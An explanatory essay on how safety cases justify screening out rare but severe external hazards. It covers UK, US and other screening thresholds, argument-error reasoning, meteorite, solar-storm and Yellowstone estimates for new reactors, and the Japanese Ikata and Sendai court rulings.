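# How safety cases justify setting aside rare but severe external hazards

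## What safety cases are and when they may set a hazard aside

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. British nuclear operators must produce one as a condition of their site licence, and the Ministry of Defence uses them for military equipment. Developers of waste stores, high-containment laboratories, data centres and AI systems face a similar task. They have to consider external hazards as well as the system itself, because an earthquake, a flood or a falling aircraft can wreck a plant even when its staff have done everything right. There are too many possible external events, including meteorite strikes, to analyse them all in detail, so every safety case leaves some out and should give a reason for each omission.

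The reasons given for setting a hazard aside are often brief, such as a very low estimated likelihood or a sentence saying that the design already withstands something worse. A hazard dismissed at this stage gets no further attention, so a weak reason can leave a serious risk unaddressed. The danger is greatest for rare, severe events, because there is little experience to check the reasoning against.

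### The basic terms

The Ministry of Defence defines a safety case in ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of its online safety guidance. The argument must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid", and the evidence may be factual, historical, analytical, drawn from tests, or a matter of judgement. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses Britain's nuclear sites, describes a trail from claims through arguments to evidence in the draft text of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026). For example, an operator might claim that the cooling pumps will keep running through a flood, and argue that the pump-room floor stands above any flood it needs to plan for. The evidence would be tide records, a survey of the floor height, and a judgement about how far the records apply to the next sixty years.

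An external hazard is a natural or human-caused event that starts outside the system and could damage it. A tsunami is an external hazard, while a fire in the plant's own turbine hall is an internal one. ONR's *External Hazards* (2023), the regulator's guide for inspectors, identifies two features that make external hazards difficult to deal with. The operator has little or no control over whether they happen, so it can't use the best remedy, which is to remove the hazard. A single event can also strike the whole site at once, along with the power lines and roads around it. Engineers call this a common cause. For example, two emergency generators might each fail once in every hundred times they are needed. If their failures are independent, both will fail once in every 10,000 times, but if a wave floods the room they share, both will fail.

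A hazard's frequency is the expected number of events per year at the site, so an event expected once in 10,000 years has a frequency of 10^-4 per year. For floods, earthquakes and high winds, analysts draw a hazard curve, which plots each severity against the frequency of events that exceed it. If the curve for a coastal site passes through five metres at 10^-4, floods higher than five metres are expected about once in 10,000 years. Other hazards are "discrete". Aircraft, for instance, have no smooth curve because they come in a finite number of types. ONR notes that instrument records typically go back only 100 to 150 years. The average interval between events at 10^-4 is therefore 70 to 100 times longer than the record, and at 10^-7 it is some 70,000 to 100,000 times longer. Analysts extend the record with historical and geological evidence where they can, and fit statistical models to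 estimate the rest.

The design basis event is the most severe event that the designers plan for the site to withstand. If they build the sea wall for a five-metre flood, that flood is the design basis event, and a seven-metre flood is beyond the design basis. Operators must still consider the seven-metre flood. ONR expects them to look for cliff edges, points at which a slightly worse event has far worse effects. The top of the sea wall is a cliff edge because the site stays dry until the water reaches it.

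Screening means deciding that a hazard needs no detailed analysis, and recording why. A screening threshold is the frequency or risk below which a hazard may be screened out. An analyst for a plant hundreds of kilometres inland can screen out tsunamis in one sentence. But analysts have to know a fair amount about a hazard before dismissing it, and ONR warns that screening can make up a major part of the whole hazard analysis.

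### One multiplication, and sixty years

Behind nearly every estimate stands the same product:

damage frequency = hazard frequency × conditional damage probability

The second factor is the chance of severe damage once the event happens. If earthquakes above a certain strength hit a site once in 100,000 years (10^-5 a year), and one in ten of them would damage the reactor's fuel, the frequency of fuel damage from such earthquakes is 10^-6 a year. With a full hazard curve, the analyst does this for each band of severity and adds the results. A probabilistic risk assessment does the same across all the modelled accident sequences. For a reactor, the usual total is the core damage frequency, which is the expected number of fuel-damaging accidents per year.

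Either factor can be small enough to justify dismissing a hazard, and an error in either changes the estimated risk by the same proportion. Analysts who know little about the second factor, the probability that a hit causes a disaster, often set it to one. This assumption is conservative because it can only overstate the risk.

Annual frequencies are easier to grasp when converted to probabilities over a plant's lifetime. At 10^-4 a year, the chance of at least one event in 60 years of operation is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^60, or about 0.6%. (For numbers this small, multiplying by 60 gives practically the same answer.) At 10^-7 a year, the 60-year chance is about six in a million. Across 100 sites with independent hazards at 10^-4 a year, the chance that at least one site meets an event beyond its design basis within 60 years is about 45%. Such an event need not cause an accident, since well-built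 plants have safety margin beyond their design basis.

A single long-lived facility has the same problem. Over 10,000 years, an event with a yearly chance of 10^-4 has a 63% chance of occurring. ONR accepts that a permanent fuel repository would face its design basis event repeatedly unless its designers chose a rarer one. The US rule for the proposed repository at Yucca Mountain puts its cut-off for setting events aside at one chance in 100 million per year. All these conversions assume a constant yearly chance, which a warming climate makes doubtful for coastal floods.

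### Grounds for leaving a hazard out

Regulators and standards bodies have written down most of the accepted reasons for setting a hazard aside. The fullest collection is *Examination of Approaches for Screening External Hazards for Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), from the Nuclear Energy Agency, part of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The agency began this line of work after the 2011 Fukushima accident and surveyed the rules of six countries and several international bodies.

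The simplest reason to set a hazard aside is that it is too rare. ONR gives meteorite strikes as a likely example. The justification then depends entirely on the frequency estimate, which comes from a model because no site has a record of such events to count.

An analyst may also set a hazard aside if its events are too mild to matter, however often they happen. The analyst looks for a maximum credible event, the worst that the source could physically produce. For example, a nearby tank farm can release no more toxic gas than its tanks hold, so if the plant can cope with all the tanks emptying at once, the frequency doesn't matter. This is the strongest ground for exclusion when the physical limit is real. Such limits are hard to find for weather and many other natural hazards. The Nuclear Energy Agency found almost no literature that establishes them, and the Western European regulators'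 association calls the matter "a difficult area for many hazards".

A safety case can often set a hazard aside because the designers have already analysed a worse one. Canadian rules let an operator treat the accidental crash of a small aircraft as covered by the loads of a tornado. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) makes this safe by adding the condition that both events must affect the same equipment in the same way. The Canadian comparison works for the impact on the walls, but aircraft carry fuel, so the operator still has to consider fire.

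A safety case may also set aside a hazard that develops slowly enough for the operator to respond. For example, a drought that lowers the river supplying the cooling water gives the operator weeks to shut the reactor down. Both the IAEA and the Canadian regulator accept this reason. It assumes that somebody is watching the river and has the authority to act, so the evidence for it should be about the organisation.

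Rules or conventions in the field exclude some events. German safety requirements tell designers to base the analysis of an accidental aircraft crash on one fighter jet, the F-4 Phantom, with set parameters. In Britain, the external hazards inspectors leave most malicious threats to their colleagues in security. The Nuclear Energy Agency notes that nuclear risk assessments omit armed conflict and pandemics, although history suggests that these return every few decades to every few centuries, so rarity cannot be the reason for omitting them. When a rule assigns an event to another body, the omission is justified only to the extent that the other body deals with the event properly.

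The last ground for setting a hazard aside is that the event would be so destructive that the facility would add little to the harm. Neither the IAEA's list nor the Canadian one includes this ground. The argument is that if an asteroid several kilometres wide hit the region, nobody would be left downwind for the reactor to harm. The relevant measure is the harm the event would do with the facility there, minus the harm it would do without it. This difference may well be close to zero for a continent-wide catastrophe, but it is the entire harm from the radiation accident if an impact breaks open the plant and spares the towns around it. An author who uses this ground therefore has to address mid-sized events separately, and these are also more frequent than the largest ones.

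The Nuclear Energy Agency makes a related argument for what it calls an "absolute threshold". It argues that risk assessments already omit global disasters such as pandemics and large asteroid strikes, so they can also omit local events that are even rarer, at 10^-8 to 10^-7 a year, and that including these events would make the results lopsided. This argument is weaker than it looks. Leaving out pandemics might be a mistake, and leaving out other events as well would not correct it. A pandemic's frequency also doesn't measure its effect on a reactor.

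Several of these rule-makers also want the dismissal of a hazard documented. The US standard calls for analysts to confirm the dismissal by walking round the plant and its surroundings, and the Canadian standard calls for them to justify both the method and each use of it.

### The numbers

Britain's screening level for discrete hazards is 10^-7 a year, or once in ten million years. ONR, the nuclear regulator, links this figure to the frequency at which it considers the risk from a single class of accident negligible. An operator can still dismiss a more frequent hazard by showing that its consequences pose no significant threat to nuclear safety.

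The design basis levels are higher. For natural hazards, the designer uses a conservative estimate of the severity expected to be exceeded once in 10,000 years (10^-4 per year). For accidents of human origin, the threshold is about 10^-5 on a best estimate. These levels are closer than they look, because ONR generally takes "conservatively" to mean around the 84th percentile of the uncertainty, so analysts think the true 10^-4 severity is about 84% likely to be lower than the estimate. ONR notes that the result may differ little from an average estimate at 10^-5. A discrete hazard between 10^-5 and 10^-7 has no design basis event, but the operator must still include it in the risk assessment.

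Under the 2013 edition of the main US standard for reactor risk assessment, a hazard can be set aside in any one of three ways. It can meet the criteria in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's review plan. Alternatively, a demonstrably conservative analysis can show that the design basis event occurs less than once in 100,000 years and has less than a one in ten chance of damaging the core when it does. Such an analysis can also show that the core damage frequency from the hazard is below 10^-6 a year. The second and third ways give the same core damage frequency, since 10^-5 × 0.1 = 10^-6. The criteria for new reactors are tighter.

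Other countries have their own levels, and they do not all measure the same thing. The figures below come from the Nuclear Energy Agency, except for those in the British row.

| Country or body | Screen out below (per year) | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 10^-7 | The hazard itself, if discrete |
| United States | 10^-6 | Core damage caused by the hazard |
| Canada (existing reactors) | 10^-7 | Large radioactive release caused by the hazard |
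| Switzerland | 10^-9 | Core or fuel damage caused by the hazard |
| ASAMPSA_e (European research project) | 10^-7, or 1% of the plant's total if that is lower | Fuel damage caused by the hazard |

A hazard that strikes a site at a frequency of 5 × 10^-7 a year and damages the fuel one time in ten has a damage frequency of 5 × 10^-8 a year. An American analyst may drop it because that damage frequency is 20 times below the American limit. A British analyst may not drop it on frequency grounds, because the hazard itself occurs more often than once in ten million years. Nor may a Swiss analyst, because the damage frequency is 50 times the Swiss limit.

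The Nuclear Energy Agency found design and screening levels ranging from 10^-4 down to 10^-9, many with no stated reason. Some rules compare the hazard with the plant's own total risk, so two plants can treat an identical hazard differently. The rules took almost no account of uncertainty. Many give a number without specifying whether it refers to the mean, the median or an upper bound, and for rare events that choice can determine whether a hazard is screened out. Suppose an estimate has the lopsided (lognormal) spread that is common in this field, and its upper 95% limit is 100 times its median. The mean is then about 50 times the median. A hazard with a median frequency of 5 × 10^-8 would fall below a screening threshold of 10^-7, but its mean, 2.5 × 10^-6, would be well above it. The agency notes that internal events can also be highly uncertain, since the estimated frequency of a small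 coolant leak spans three orders of magnitude.

The current British figures still apply, but they may change soon. ONR's current principles date from 2014, and the 2023 guide interprets them. ONR consulted on a full rewrite of the principles from 27 July to 18 September 2026, and its *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026) gives December 2026 as the expected date of the final version.

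The draft principle on screening contains no number. It calls for a systematic process based on each hazard's contribution to nuclear safety risk and a justification for every exclusion, and it allows "qualitative or bespoke judgements" for some hazards. The design basis line for accidents of human origin stays at 10^-5. For natural hazards, ONR now proposes a range, from 10^-4 to 10^-5 with suitable conservatism, or another approach that the operator can justify from the regulator's risk framework. ONR's *Consultation Document* (2026) gives the aim as flexibility and less "unintended prescription". The guide beneath the principles could keep the 10^-7 level however the principles change. If it does not, British operators will have more freedom to choose their cut-off but will also have to justify their choice more fully.

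The draft also tells inspectors not to press for improvements once a risk is low enough, which means 10^-7 a year for accidents killing 100 people or more. ONR applies this only if the estimate is credible.

### When the argument itself is wrong

How credible can a figure like 10^-7 be? Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, gave the question a precise form. A calculated probability holds only if the reasoning behind it is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound". A safety report gives P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound. What everyone wants is P(X), and the two are related by

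P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

The second term is the contribution of argument error, the chance that the reasoning behind an estimate is itself wrong. It hardly matters for everyday risks, but for tiny ones it can be much larger than the first term. In the paper's example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of the catastrophe if it is, the total chance is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

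A flaw rate of one in a thousand is not a harsh estimate for expert work. Ord and colleagues based it partly on a retraction study's estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the best ones. The figure is rough, because safety calculations are not journal papers and physics may be less prone to error than medicine. On the other hand, many flawed papers are never retracted, which suggests a higher rate. Ord and colleagues divide possible flaws into those of theory, model and calculation. Their example of a bad model is the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, whose designers overlooked the contribution of one lithium isotope and got a yield of 15 megatons instead of the four to eight they expected.

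Ord and colleagues used particle colliders as their main test case. Critics feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven, in the United States, might create "strangelets", clumps of an exotic form of matter that could convert the whole Earth into the same matter. Physicists answered that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years without harm to the stars, and one team put the risk below 2 × 10^-9 per year of operation. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in that team's reasoning. If each step has a one in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the whole argument has about a 0.3% chance of failing, which is more than a million times the risk it was meant to bound.

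The safety argument did have a flaw. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety, because if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be alive to record it. When they corrected for this, they estimated the risk at below 10^-12 a year, lower than before. Experts had missed a real error in a high-profile safety argument, but correcting it did not overturn the conclusion.

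"Probing the Improbable" applies this reasoning to the safety report for the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. Destroying the Earth would kill at least the 6.5 billion people then alive. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, the chance that the safety argument is flawed and disaster follows must stay below 1.5 × 10^-7. Even if only one argument in 10,000 of this quality is flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must then be under 0.15%. The paper finds no grounds for assuming a figure that low and concludes that the safety report should not be the final word, though it credits the report for using three separate lines of reasoning that support each other.

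For a reactor or a waste store the stakes are far smaller, but the sum is the same. Say that an operator claims a frequency of 10^-8 a year for some external event. There is one chance in 1,000 that the argument is wrong, and if it is wrong the true frequency is 10^-5. Then

P(X) = 10^-8 × 0.999 + 10^-5 × 0.001 ≈ 2 × 10^-8

and the risk has doubled. Half of it now comes from the chance of being mistaken. Refining the model until it yields 10^-10 would barely help, because the error term stays at 10^-8. The same reasoning gives a check on Britain's screening level. If one argument in 1,000 is wrong, a claim of 10^-7 is believable only where a wrong argument would still leave the event rarer than about once in 10,000 years.

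The 10^-5 in this example is itself a guess. With 10^-4 the risk rises elevenfold, and with 10^-6 it rises by only a tenth, so the result seems to depend on how the user feels about the hazard. Ord and colleagues concede most of this. They write that "we really have very little idea" what value to give P(X|not A), and claim only that crude guesses are enough to change how one should read a very small number. They also address the objection that an error could just as well make the true risk lower, replying that an estimate of one in a billion leaves very little room for that.

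Given their concession, a safety case can use the formula to show how much a dismissal depends on the argument being right, but not to supply a corrected frequency to compare with a threshold. Evidence can still inform the guess, since for many hazards an analyst can ask what the cruder evidence would suggest without the detailed model. A second argument helps more than a finer calculation. If two independent arguments each have one chance in 1,000 of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is one in a million, and the error term in the example drops from 10^-8 to 10^-11. But two analyses that draw on the same earthquake catalogue or the same crash statistics are not independent, and a flaw in the shared data would undermine both.

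## Meteorites, solar storms and giant eruptions at new reactors

An analyst for an older American reactor can dismiss a meteorite strike with a short calculation. For the newest reactors, the same calculation gives a figure above the limit, although meteorites are no more likely to hit them. In a conference paper, *Screening of Other External Hazards in Generation III+ and Generation IV*, Fiely, Gaussa and colleagues (2026) at Westinghouse, the American company behind the AP1000 reactor, make rough estimates for meteorites, solar storms and volcanic super-eruptions. None of the three falls below the limit. They suggest ways to relax the rules, including letting analysts ignore any event that would devastate a continent or the world whether or not a reactor was there.

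### Why a safer reactor faces a stricter limit

The usual US limit for leaving out a hazard is a core damage frequency of 10^-6 a year. For new designs with a much lower risk, such as those whose core damage frequency from internal events (burst pipes, failed pumps and so on) is below 10^-6 a year, *RG 1.200, Rev. 3*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) guide to acceptable risk assessments, states that the limit "should be adjusted according to the relative baseline risk value".

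The guide gives no adjusted limit, so Fiely and colleagues calculate one. American plants may make voluntary changes on risk grounds as long as their total core damage frequency stays below about 10^-4 a year, and the usual limit of 10^-6 is 1% of that. A new reactor has an internal core damage frequency of around 10^-6 a year, so the same 1% gives a limit of 10^-8. The limit for the alternative route, which covers hazards with less than a one in ten chance of damaging the core, falls by the same factor, from 10^-5 to 10^-7 a year. The slides for the talk (Gaussa, Kuhns and Fiely, 2026) list 10^-8 as the criterion for new plants without qualification, though it is the engineers' own reading of the guide. Applying 1% literally would give the AP1000 an even lower limit of about 4 × 10^-9 a year, because its internal core damage frequency is about 4 × 10^-7.

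The AP1000's risk estimates show why the rule requires more analysis for a safer plant. Fiely and colleagues take the estimates from a 2026 licence application for the two reactors of this type at Vogtle in Georgia. Internal events contribute 4 × 10^-7 a year, floods 2 × 10^-7, fires 7 × 10^-7 and an allowance for earthquakes 9 × 10^-7, for a total of 2.2 × 10^-6. Each contribution is below the old limit of 10^-6, so an analyst could have left out earthquakes, which make up 41% of the plant's estimated risk.

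An assessment with a gap that large would be a poor guide to everyday decisions, such as how long a pump may stay out of service for repair. To keep the assessment nearly complete, the limit has to fall along with the total. The limit is therefore there to keep the model nearly complete, not to mark the point where a danger to the public becomes tolerable. Fiely and colleagues are right that a meteorite threatens the neighbours of a new plant no more than those of an old one. Their objection is strongest if including meteorites in the model would never change a decision.

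A limit set without regard to the plant's own risk can be even stricter. According to the Nuclear Energy Agency's survey, Switzerland's limit is a tenth of the figure that is a problem for Westinghouse.

### The meteorite sum

Fiely and colleagues start from a formula for how often objects hit the Earth. The number of impacts per year by objects wider than L kilometres is

1.8368 × 10^-6 × L^-2.354

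This gives a rate of 0.0108 a year for objects wider than 25 metres and 0.0021 for those wider than 50 metres. The difference, 0.0087 a year, is the rate for objects between 25 and 50 metres wide, or one somewhere on Earth every 115 years.

The engineers then estimate how close such an object must come to wreck a plant. They use an online impact simulator and assume dense rock arriving at 23 kilometres a second and an angle of 45 degrees. An impact can do harm through shaking, heat, flying debris and blast, and they judge that blast reaches furthest. They count a plant as damaged if the blast wind there exceeds 100 miles an hour. For objects in the 25 to 50 metre class, winds exceed that speed within 24 kilometres.

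A circle of that radius covers about 1,810 of the Earth's 510 million square kilometres of surface, so about 3.5 impacts in every million would land close enough to a given plant. Multiplying by 0.0087 gives 3.1 × 10^-8 a year, three times the new limit from one class of object alone.

Fiely and colleagues repeat this for 17 size classes. The table below condenses them into six.

| Diameter | Impacts anywhere on Earth, per year | Radius of damage | Impacts that damage a given plant, per year | Share of total |
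|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 10 m | 1.5 | 1 km | 9.3 × 10^-9 | 14% |
| 10 to 25 m | 0.083 | 1 km | 5 × 10^-10 | 1% |
| 25 to 50 m | 0.0087 | 24 km | 3.1 × 10^-8 | 47% |
| 50 to 100 m | 0.0017 | 22 to 26 km | 5.6 × 10^-9 | 8% |
| 100 m to 1.5 km | 0.00041 | 50 to 400 km | 1.2 × 10^-8 | 18% |
| Over 1.5 km | 7.07 × 10^-7 | 1,350 km | 7.9 × 10^-9 | 12% |

The engineers give the total as 6.15 × 10^-8 a year. Their rows add up to 6.59 × 10^-8, but both figures are at least six times the limit, so the result is the same. Objects of 25 to 50 metres account for about half of the total. Larger objects damage a wider area but arrive much less often, and smaller ones do almost no damage unless they hit the plant itself.

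Much depends on the radius for the 25 to 50 metre class. At 24 kilometres, it is slightly larger than the 22 kilometres for objects of 50 to 75 metres, and the engineers don't explain why. They acknowledge that 100 miles an hour is a conservative threshold and that new reactors can probably withstand stronger winds. Area grows with the square of the radius, so if every radius in the table were 2.6 times too large, the corrected total would be nearly seven times smaller and would just meet the limit. Fiely and colleagues argue from experience with other hazards that a more accurate wind threshold would still leave further work to do, but they don't calculate its effect.

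The alternative route looks more promising than they suggest. The total strike frequency is below 10^-7 a year, so an analyst would only have to show that fewer than one strike in ten damages the core. A plant built to survive tornadoes may well meet that condition in a 100-mile-an-hour wind. The estimate omits falling satellites. It also assumes that the object hits land, so the analysis for a coastal plant would have to add impact tsunamis.

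The bottom row of the table covers objects wider than 1.5 kilometres, which hit the Earth about 7.07 × 10^-7 times a year. Fiely and colleagues represent the whole class by a five-kilometre object with a damage radius of 1,350 kilometres, and multiply the impact frequency by the share of the Earth's surface inside that circle, 1.1%. The result is 7.9 × 10^-9 a year, just under the limit. Yet they also describe such impacts as global catastrophes, and they concede in a note to the table that scaling by area "may be optimistic". Without the scaling, the row's frequency would be 7.07 × 10^-7 a year, about seventy times the limit and twelve times the rest of the table combined.

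The unscaled figure also overstates the risk, because it counts an impact in Siberia as wrecking a reactor in Georgia. The true risk depends on how likely a distant reactor is to lose its cooling in the following months, when the grid might be down, supplies cut off and staff absent. The paper does not estimate that chance, but if it is more than about 0.3%, this row alone exceeds the limit.

### Solar storms and an estimate from zero events

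Eruptions on the Sun can disturb the Earth's magnetic field, which drives currents through long power lines. The currents can destroy transformers and black out the grid, so that a plant must cool its reactor without outside power for a long time. A strong enough storm might also disable the plant's instruments and digital controls.

Fiely and colleagues sort solar storms into three sizes. Small ones reach the Earth regularly and do no harm. For storms stronger than the one in March 1989, they take a published rate of 0.0196 a year, or about one in 51 years, and assume that the grid fails and does not come back. They put the chance of core damage at a new reactor in that case at one in a million or less. Multiplying the two gives about 2 × 10^-8 a year. They describe this as "on the order of" 10^-8 and at the threshold, though it is twice the threshold.

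Analysts have no observed rate for solar storms larger than any on record, so they use a 2012 study by Carolus Schrijver and colleagues, who reasoned that an extremely energetic flare needs extremely large sunspots. A flare of 10^34 ergs, for example, would need spots covering over a tenth of the visible face of the Sun, which people could see with the naked eye. Astronomers have recorded no sunspots large enough for a flare above the measured maximum in 400 years of observation, so the count of such flares over that period is zero.

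Zero events in 400 years gives an estimated frequency of zero, which nobody believes. The usual remedy is to add half an event to the count, which gives 0.5/400, or 1.25 × 10^-3 a year (once in 800 years). The half comes from the Jeffreys prior, a statistical starting point meant to assume almost nothing about the frequency. The upper 95% limit under the same model is about 4.8 × 10^-3 a year, roughly four times the estimate.

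An estimate of this kind depends far more on the length of the record than on the Sun's behaviour. A blank record of 100 years would give 5 × 10^-3 per year, and one of 4,000 years would give 1.25 × 10^-4. Reaching 10^-8 would take 50 million years of blank records. The method is still a sensible guard against overconfidence. Here it probably errs on the high side, since Schrijver's physical argument suggests that such flares are much rarer than once in 800 years.

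The storm frequency matters less than the chance of core damage that Fiely and colleagues multiply it by. They set that chance at one in a million, which brings the contribution from extreme storms down to 1.25 × 10^-9. They used the same chance for a plant that had lost the grid but kept its instruments, and they do not derive it in either case. If losing the instruments made core damage ten times likelier, extreme storms alone would exceed the limit. The paper's figures for both sizes of storm add up to about 2.1 × 10^-8.

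### Yellowstone and the evidence for it

A super-eruption ejects at least 1,000 cubic kilometres of material, which puts it in the highest grade on the volcanic scale. Yellowstone, in north-west Wyoming, has produced such eruptions. Fiely and colleagues give the chance of another as one in 730,000 a year, or 1.4 × 10^-6. They credit this figure to the US Geological Survey but cite a website called VolcanoDB. The survey calculated it by averaging the two intervals between Yellowstone's three giant eruptions, a very small sample. Fiely and colleagues call the figure "questionable".

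They then divide the country by distance. They expect near-total destruction within 60 miles of the volcano and think core damage is plausible out to 500 miles. These distances determine which reactors need an analysis of the eruption, but both come from a 2022 article in the *Express*, a British tabloid, under a headline about normal life becoming impossible within 500 miles. Their source for the scale of super-eruptions is a geology blog. Better evidence was available, since volcanologists have published models of how far Yellowstone's ash would spread. Weak sources may not matter much in a conference paper meant to illustrate a problem, but an inspector should not accept them in a safety case.

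At an old plant inside the 500-mile zone, an analyst could set the eruption aside by showing that fewer than about seven in ten such eruptions would damage the core. At a new plant, the fraction would have to be below seven in a thousand. Showing that would require a study of how ash affects air filters, cooling water and power lines.

Developers have begun such studies. TerraPower, an advanced reactor developer, has chosen a site at Kemmerer, Wyoming, about 180 miles south of the Yellowstone caldera. TerraPower (2023) asked the regulator to approve its account of the volcanic hazards there, and noted that operating and maintenance procedures might deal with some of the effects. NRC staff have also revised their volcano guide so that applicants can take credit for protective actions early in the assessment. Ash takes time to arrive and pile up, so a plant with spare filters and clear instructions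 may cope with much of it. A careful applicant might therefore get below seven in a thousand without any change to the limit.

### Three proposals and a simpler one

Fiely and colleagues offer three ways out, in no order of preference.

One alternative is to set the limit at 1% of the risk from all hazards together, instead of 1% of the internal risk. For the AP1000 this gives about 2 × 10^-8. An earlier version of the paper gave 2 × 10^-10, a hundredfold error of the kind Ord and colleagues count as calculation error, which the engineers corrected. The European ASAMPSA_e project's rule is almost the same. The change would help only modestly, since solar storms would be at the limit and meteorites would still be three times above it. It would also have the odd effect of letting a plant on a site with worse earthquakes ignore more of its other hazards, because its total risk is larger.

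Fiely and colleagues also suggest that analysts stop refining the frequency of any event that is certain to damage the core. They argue that a risk assessment is mainly useful for showing designers what to improve, and that no improvement helps against a direct hit. That is true of the walls and pumps, but the choice of site and the emergency plan are also design decisions. A risk assessment should also estimate the total risk, and an event that always destroys the core adds its full frequency to that total.

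Fiely and colleagues support this proposal with the NRC's health objectives. One of these limits the risk of prompt death from reactor accidents, for an average person living nearby, to 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. They observe that an event big enough to wreck a reactor would probably kill more neighbours than the radiation would. The objective also supports a stronger argument that they don't mention, which doesn't depend on the event itself killing anyone. Accidents kill about five in 10,000 Americans each year, so the limit is about 5 × 10^-7 a year. Even if every damaging meteorite strike led to a fatal dose for the average neighbour, the risk would be about 6.6 × 10^-8 a year, well below the limit.

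The third proposal is to leave out events that would devastate an area far larger than the plant, such as the impact of an object wider than 1.5 kilometres.

A simpler option, missing from the list, is to keep the hazard in the assessment with a rough, deliberately high figure. NRC guidance already does this for fires inside the plant. Analysts may stop studying a room in detail once a cautious estimate of its fire risk is low enough, but they still add the estimate to the plant's total. The AP1000's earthquake allowance is a similar stand-in figure. Entering meteorites at 6.6 × 10^-8 would add 3% to the AP1000's total and take an afternoon's work. An engineer could object that many overstated figures together hide a plant's real weaknesses and use up the allowance for changes to it. That objection isn't very serious for meteorites at 3%, but it would be for a site near Yellowstone, where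 entering the eruption at its full frequency would add more than 60%.

### When the event would dwarf the accident

The proposal about devastating events applies the argument that a facility would add little to the harm. Fiely and colleagues argue that if an impact kills a large part of the world's population, the consequences of a wrecked reactor are "nearly meaningless" for public health. Judging from past peer reviews, they believe the current rules may already allow this argument, and they ask for guidance that states this plainly.

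They are right about the very largest impacts, which would leave nobody downwind, but a 1.5-kilometre impactor is smaller than that. In the NASA study they take the figure from, it is the size at which a large fraction of humanity is *at risk* of dying, from the ruined climate as well as the blast. If a quarter of the world's people died, around six billion would be left, many of them living near reactors with failing grids and short supplies. They couldn't count on evacuation, clean food from elsewhere or hospital care, so a release of radiation could harm them more than it would in normal times.

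The impact would also strain every reactor in the world at once. An analyst who compares one reactor's contribution with the catastrophe will always find it negligible, but no safety case covers the combined contribution of all 400 or so reactors.

Distance is a problem for the argument even with a single plant. Fiely and colleagues apply it to a reactor within 60 miles of a super-eruption, since everything around the reactor would be destroyed. But radioactive material can travel further than 60 miles, and by their own account people between 60 and 500 miles away would survive, living under ash. The release would reach some of them. It might add little to the harm from the eruption, or volcanic flows might bury the reactor and trap much of the material, but an analyst would need to estimate these effects, and the argument leaves them out.

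The case for exclusion is weakest for events just below the cut-off. By the engineers' formula, objects between 1 and 1.5 kilometres hit the Earth about 1.1 × 10^-6 times a year, more often than all larger objects combined. Their damage radius is 340 to 400 kilometres, and most people outside it would survive the blast. The proposal about global devastation rightly keeps these objects in the assessment. The proposal about certain core damage would exclude them, along with the 25 to 50 metre objects that supply half of the total. At the edge of the smaller objects' 24-kilometre damage circle, the wind is 100 miles an hour, which would take roofs off houses but leave most of the people inside alive. If such a wind can wreck a reactor, as the calculation assumes, those survivors could then be exposed to its radiation.

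Even without the objects over 1.5 kilometres, the other rows add up to about 5.8 × 10^-8, more than five times the limit, and Fiely and colleagues acknowledge that further work would remain. Excluding the largest objects does spare the analyst from choosing between 7.9 × 10^-9 and 7.07 × 10^-7 as their value.

### Ikata, Sendai and what society accepts

Japan has faced the same kind of question at operating plants. Several could be affected by eruptions at calderas, the wide basins that form when a volcano empties its magma chamber and the ground above collapses. The Sendai plant on the island of Kyushu is about 50 kilometres from a caldera that last had a giant eruption some 30,000 years ago. The Ikata plant, on the neighbouring island of Shikoku, is about 130 kilometres from Mount Aso. Aso has had four caldera-forming eruptions in roughly 270,000 years, an average of about 1.5 × 10^-5 a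 year. That is ten times the rate for Yellowstone and 150 times Britain's screening level for discrete hazards, so a Japanese operator can hardly call such eruptions too rare to consider.

Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority, set up after the Fukushima accident, at first relied on operators having time to respond to an eruption. Under its 2013 volcano guide, an operator had to show that a pyroclastic flow (a fast avalanche of hot gas and ash) was sufficiently unlikely to reach the plant during its working life. Monitoring would confirm that the volcano remained quiet, and if it became more active, the operator would shut down the reactor and remove the fuel. Removing the fuel takes years, and many volcanologists doubted that anyone could recognise a giant eruption that far in advance.

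Residents near Sendai went to court. In April 2016 the Miyazaki branch of the Fukuoka High Court agreed with the volcanologists and called the guide unreasonable for assuming that scientists could predict the timing and size of an eruption, but it let the reactors run. The judges reasoned that Japanese society tolerates the risk of such a rare and catastrophic eruption, and that the law does not require a power plant to be safer than society expects.

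The Hiroshima High Court took the opposite view of Ikata in December 2017, and its order stopped the plant's unit 3 until 30 September 2018. No Japanese high court had halted a reactor before, according to *Hiroshima High Court's ruling suspends operations at Ikata Nuclear Power Plant* by CNIC, a Japanese group critical of nuclear power. NS Energy reported that the judges found the regulator's estimate of the risk from Aso inadequate because flows from an ancient eruption had travelled further than the 130 kilometres to the plant.

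In March 2018 the regulator responded by setting out its basic position. It wrote that giant eruptions are very rare and would devastate a vast area, but that no Japanese law or disaster plan outside the nuclear field provides for them. It concluded that society accepts the risk, and that a site is suitable unless there are signs of an approaching eruption or specific scientific grounds for expecting one. In September 2018 the Hiroshima High Court reversed itself and allowed the restart (The Japan Times, 2018). Its reasoning was similar to the regulator's. A month later the Hiroshima District Court also refused to stop the plant. World Nuclear News' *Court ruling clears way for Ikata 3 restart* quotes the presiding judge as calling the possibility of a major eruption "very low".

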